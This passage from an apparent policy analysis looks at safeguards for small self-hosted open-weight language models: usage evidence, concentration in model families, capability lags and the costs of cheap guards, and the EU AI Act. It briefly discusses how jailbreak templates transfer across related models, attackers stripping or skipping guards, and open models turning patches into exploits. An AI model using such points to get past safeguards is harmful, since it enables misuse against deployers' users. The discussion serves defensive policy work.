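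No one seems to have measured *m*, but there is some indirect evidence. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards. It classified 411 as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The number of new applications per month grew from about 30 in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. This growth began before Heretic appeared and coincided with Ollama becoming easier to use, which suggests that convenience matters more than the number of models available.

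These figures don't show that anyone moved from a guarded service, and the number of AI applications of all kinds probably grew over the same period. The applications in these figures also averaged only about seven GitHub stars, which are bookmarks users give to projects they like, so many may have hardly any users.

Attackers use open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers can offer access to hosted models, so price and convenience may attract attackers as much as the absence of guards does. The NCSC didn't say whether the open models were small.

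The evidence about hacking ability concerns leading open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a hacker using such an attack must still get people to visit a malicious website. Lambert had argued that freely available models of this strength would speed up existing trends in cybercrime without causing a disaster. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerabilities, Lambert largely stood by that view but was nervous about it.

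A more basic objection is that an attacker who runs a model can switch the guard off or never install it. Better guards for small deployers therefore mainly protect those deployers' users and prevent strangers from misusing their systems. Even against strangers, a password protects an exposed host more effectively, because it stops everyone who doesn't have it, while a guard stops only the requests it recognises as harmful.

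The conclusion that large providers' results overstate overall safety is best supported for harms that require little skill. For expert misuse, large open-weight models are the bigger concern, and cheaper guards for small deployers would do little to reduce the risk from those models.

### Dependence on a few model families

People who run local models are spread across thousands of networks but depend on a few developers. SentinelLABS ranked model families by observations, hosts and days of hosting, and Llama came first, Qwen2 second and Gemma 2 third on all three measures. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts, about 23% of the total.

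Downloads from Hugging Face are also concentrated. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. Among 4,121 models that others had fine-tuned, 52 accounted for 80% of the fine-tuned versions.

Longpre and colleagues found a different trend when they counted developers instead of models. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to over 50%, even with each modified model credited to the original's developer. They excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. Their data also includes image generators and other kinds of models, so it doesn't contradict the scan's finding about language models on home machines and small servers. They warn that DeepSeek and Qwen may be starting a new period of concentration.

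Chang and colleagues found that the jailbreak template that works best on one model is much more likely to work best on another if the two share a pretraining run. An attacker who finds a good template for a popular model can therefore expect it to work on many models derived from it. SentinelLABS raises a similar concern about the compressed format Q4_K_M, which 48% of hosts use, because a flaw in how models in this format handle certain text could affect all of them at once. The risk is hypothetical, as SentinelLABS gives no example of such a flaw.

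Good defaults can spread in the same way. Small models from the three leading families all did much worse than Phi-3.5-mini in Pal's tests. If the next small models in these families matched Phi-3.5-mini, many deployers would benefit without buying or configuring anything. Only those who updated would benefit, though, and in the scan, families from 2024 were still the most common in 2025.

Other people often compress a model after its developer has finished testing it. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress and adapt models. The evidence on whether compression weakens safety is mixed, so developers should test both the original model and the four-bit versions that most people run.

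Software that distributes models has a similar influence. The Dolphin family, which has no safeguards, powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs identified, mainly because developers can install it through Ollama with a single command. A guard equally easy to install, or included with the model by default, might also spread quickly, but nobody has tested this on a large scale.

### How falling prices and better open models move the floor

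A capability floor measured one year may matter less the next, because the same hardware can run better models. But attackers get better models too, so the strength a guard needs can also rise.

The best open-weight models are now months behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a closed model first matched each leading open model's score on a combined benchmark. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. The comparison covers only closed models that the public can use, so the gap to the laboratories' private models is probably longer.

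The lag in cyber capabilities was similar. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index by the research group Epoch AI. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had earlier measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two results use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

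One response to such a short lag is that restricting access to the strongest closed models achieves little. Uren (2026) argues this in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic released only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues reply that the head start was useful because defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. A few months of protection can therefore be valuable if someone uses the time to fix vulnerabilities, but it is less valuable against harms that no software update can prevent.

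None of these lags applies directly to small models. Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up some 550 gigabytes even at four bits each. On an index that Mozilla cites, the best model that ran on a single GPU in September 2026 was 23 points behind the overall leader, and the best that ran on one server was 10 behind.

For deployers on small budgets, the price of a fixed level of ability matters more. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold per year on average. The cost fell at a rate of 75-fold per year just after a model first reached a score, and 4.7-fold per year two years later.

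The slower rate is probably the better guide for guards, since recognising familiar harms is not a new ability. Mozilla reports that the list price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold per year. Prices can also rise. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for output to at least 2.3 times the previous level. These prices are for general-purpose models, and nobody has published a similar series for the ability to recognise harm.

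Staff time usually costs a small deployer more than computing does, and even a rapid fall in computing prices would do little to reduce that cost. AI may make some of the staff's work cheaper too, for example by labelling training examples.

As models improve, an absolute floor should fall in the sense that matters to deployers, because a model that can apply a given policy will need less memory and cost less to run. The effect on a relative floor is uncertain. If a deployer upgrades both the protected model and its guard, the gap between them may stay the same. If the deployer upgrades only the protected model, the new model may be able to decode requests that the old guard can't read.

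### Who could carry the burden

SentinelLABS describes a mismatch between the few laboratories that determine what models can do and the thousands of separate operators responsible for how those models behave. The researchers couldn't classify the network of 16% or 19% of hosts, depending on the method, so a regulator or security team often wouldn't know which operator to contact.

Model developers can do the work once for everyone who uses their model. They have the staff, training data and computing power to train a small model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. They could also publish a probe with the weights, so that each deployer wouldn't have to collect examples. The probe would probably remain useful after some fine-tuning, given the earlier evidence that probes carry over to models derived from the same base. But developers can't know each deployer's rules or prevent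 someone from removing the safeguards.

Hosting platforms can affect how easily people find models and guards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards, of which Hugging Face had labelled only 16.52% as unsuitable for some audiences. Deleting models is less effective than it seems because copies survive under other accounts and on other sites. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Removing such an account may still reduce casual use, since convenience seems to drive demand, but platforms can probably do more good by making a guard as easy to install as a model.

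Public funders are best placed to pay for work that many deployers need but no company can easily sell, such as labelled examples in languages with few speakers. Switzerland provides a precedent. According to Mozilla, a public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Governments also pay for safety testing. AISI tests leading open models, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Similar tests of popular small models and guards, in the compressed form people run, would save deployers from having to run their own.

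That leaves deployers with the work that depends on their own service, including testing a guard on their users' requests and deciding how many false alarms to accept. They also control who can reach the model. Keeping Ollama closed to the internet is free and prevents strangers from using the machine at its owner's expense. Defences outside the model also matter, because attackers who run their own models won't add guards to them. Martin reports that the NCSC believes standard security practices would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.

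This division of work depends on goodwill, because developers and platforms would bear much of the cost while others received most of the benefit.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, changes this only slightly for small models. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, don't have to meet the first two requirements. A licence that restricts how people use the model, as Llama's does, probably doesn't qualify.

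The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 55, providers must test these models against attacks and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so an 8B model would exceed this threshold only after about 200 trillion tokens, about 14 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but the duty to test for attacks will normally apply only to models much larger than 8B.

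The duties of an organisation that runs a model depend mainly on what it uses the model for. If the system counts as "high-risk", as many systems for screening job applicants do, Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. For an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the main requirement is that users can tell they are talking to a machine. The Act doesn't specifically require a guard model in either case, though a provider of a high-risk system might need one to meet its general duty to manage risks.

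A small business that builds a chatbot on an open model and offers it under its own name may count as the new system's provider and so have more duties than a deployer. Someone who runs a model at home for purely personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act. These duties may therefore not cover many of the residential hosts in the Ollama scan, even though strangers can use them.
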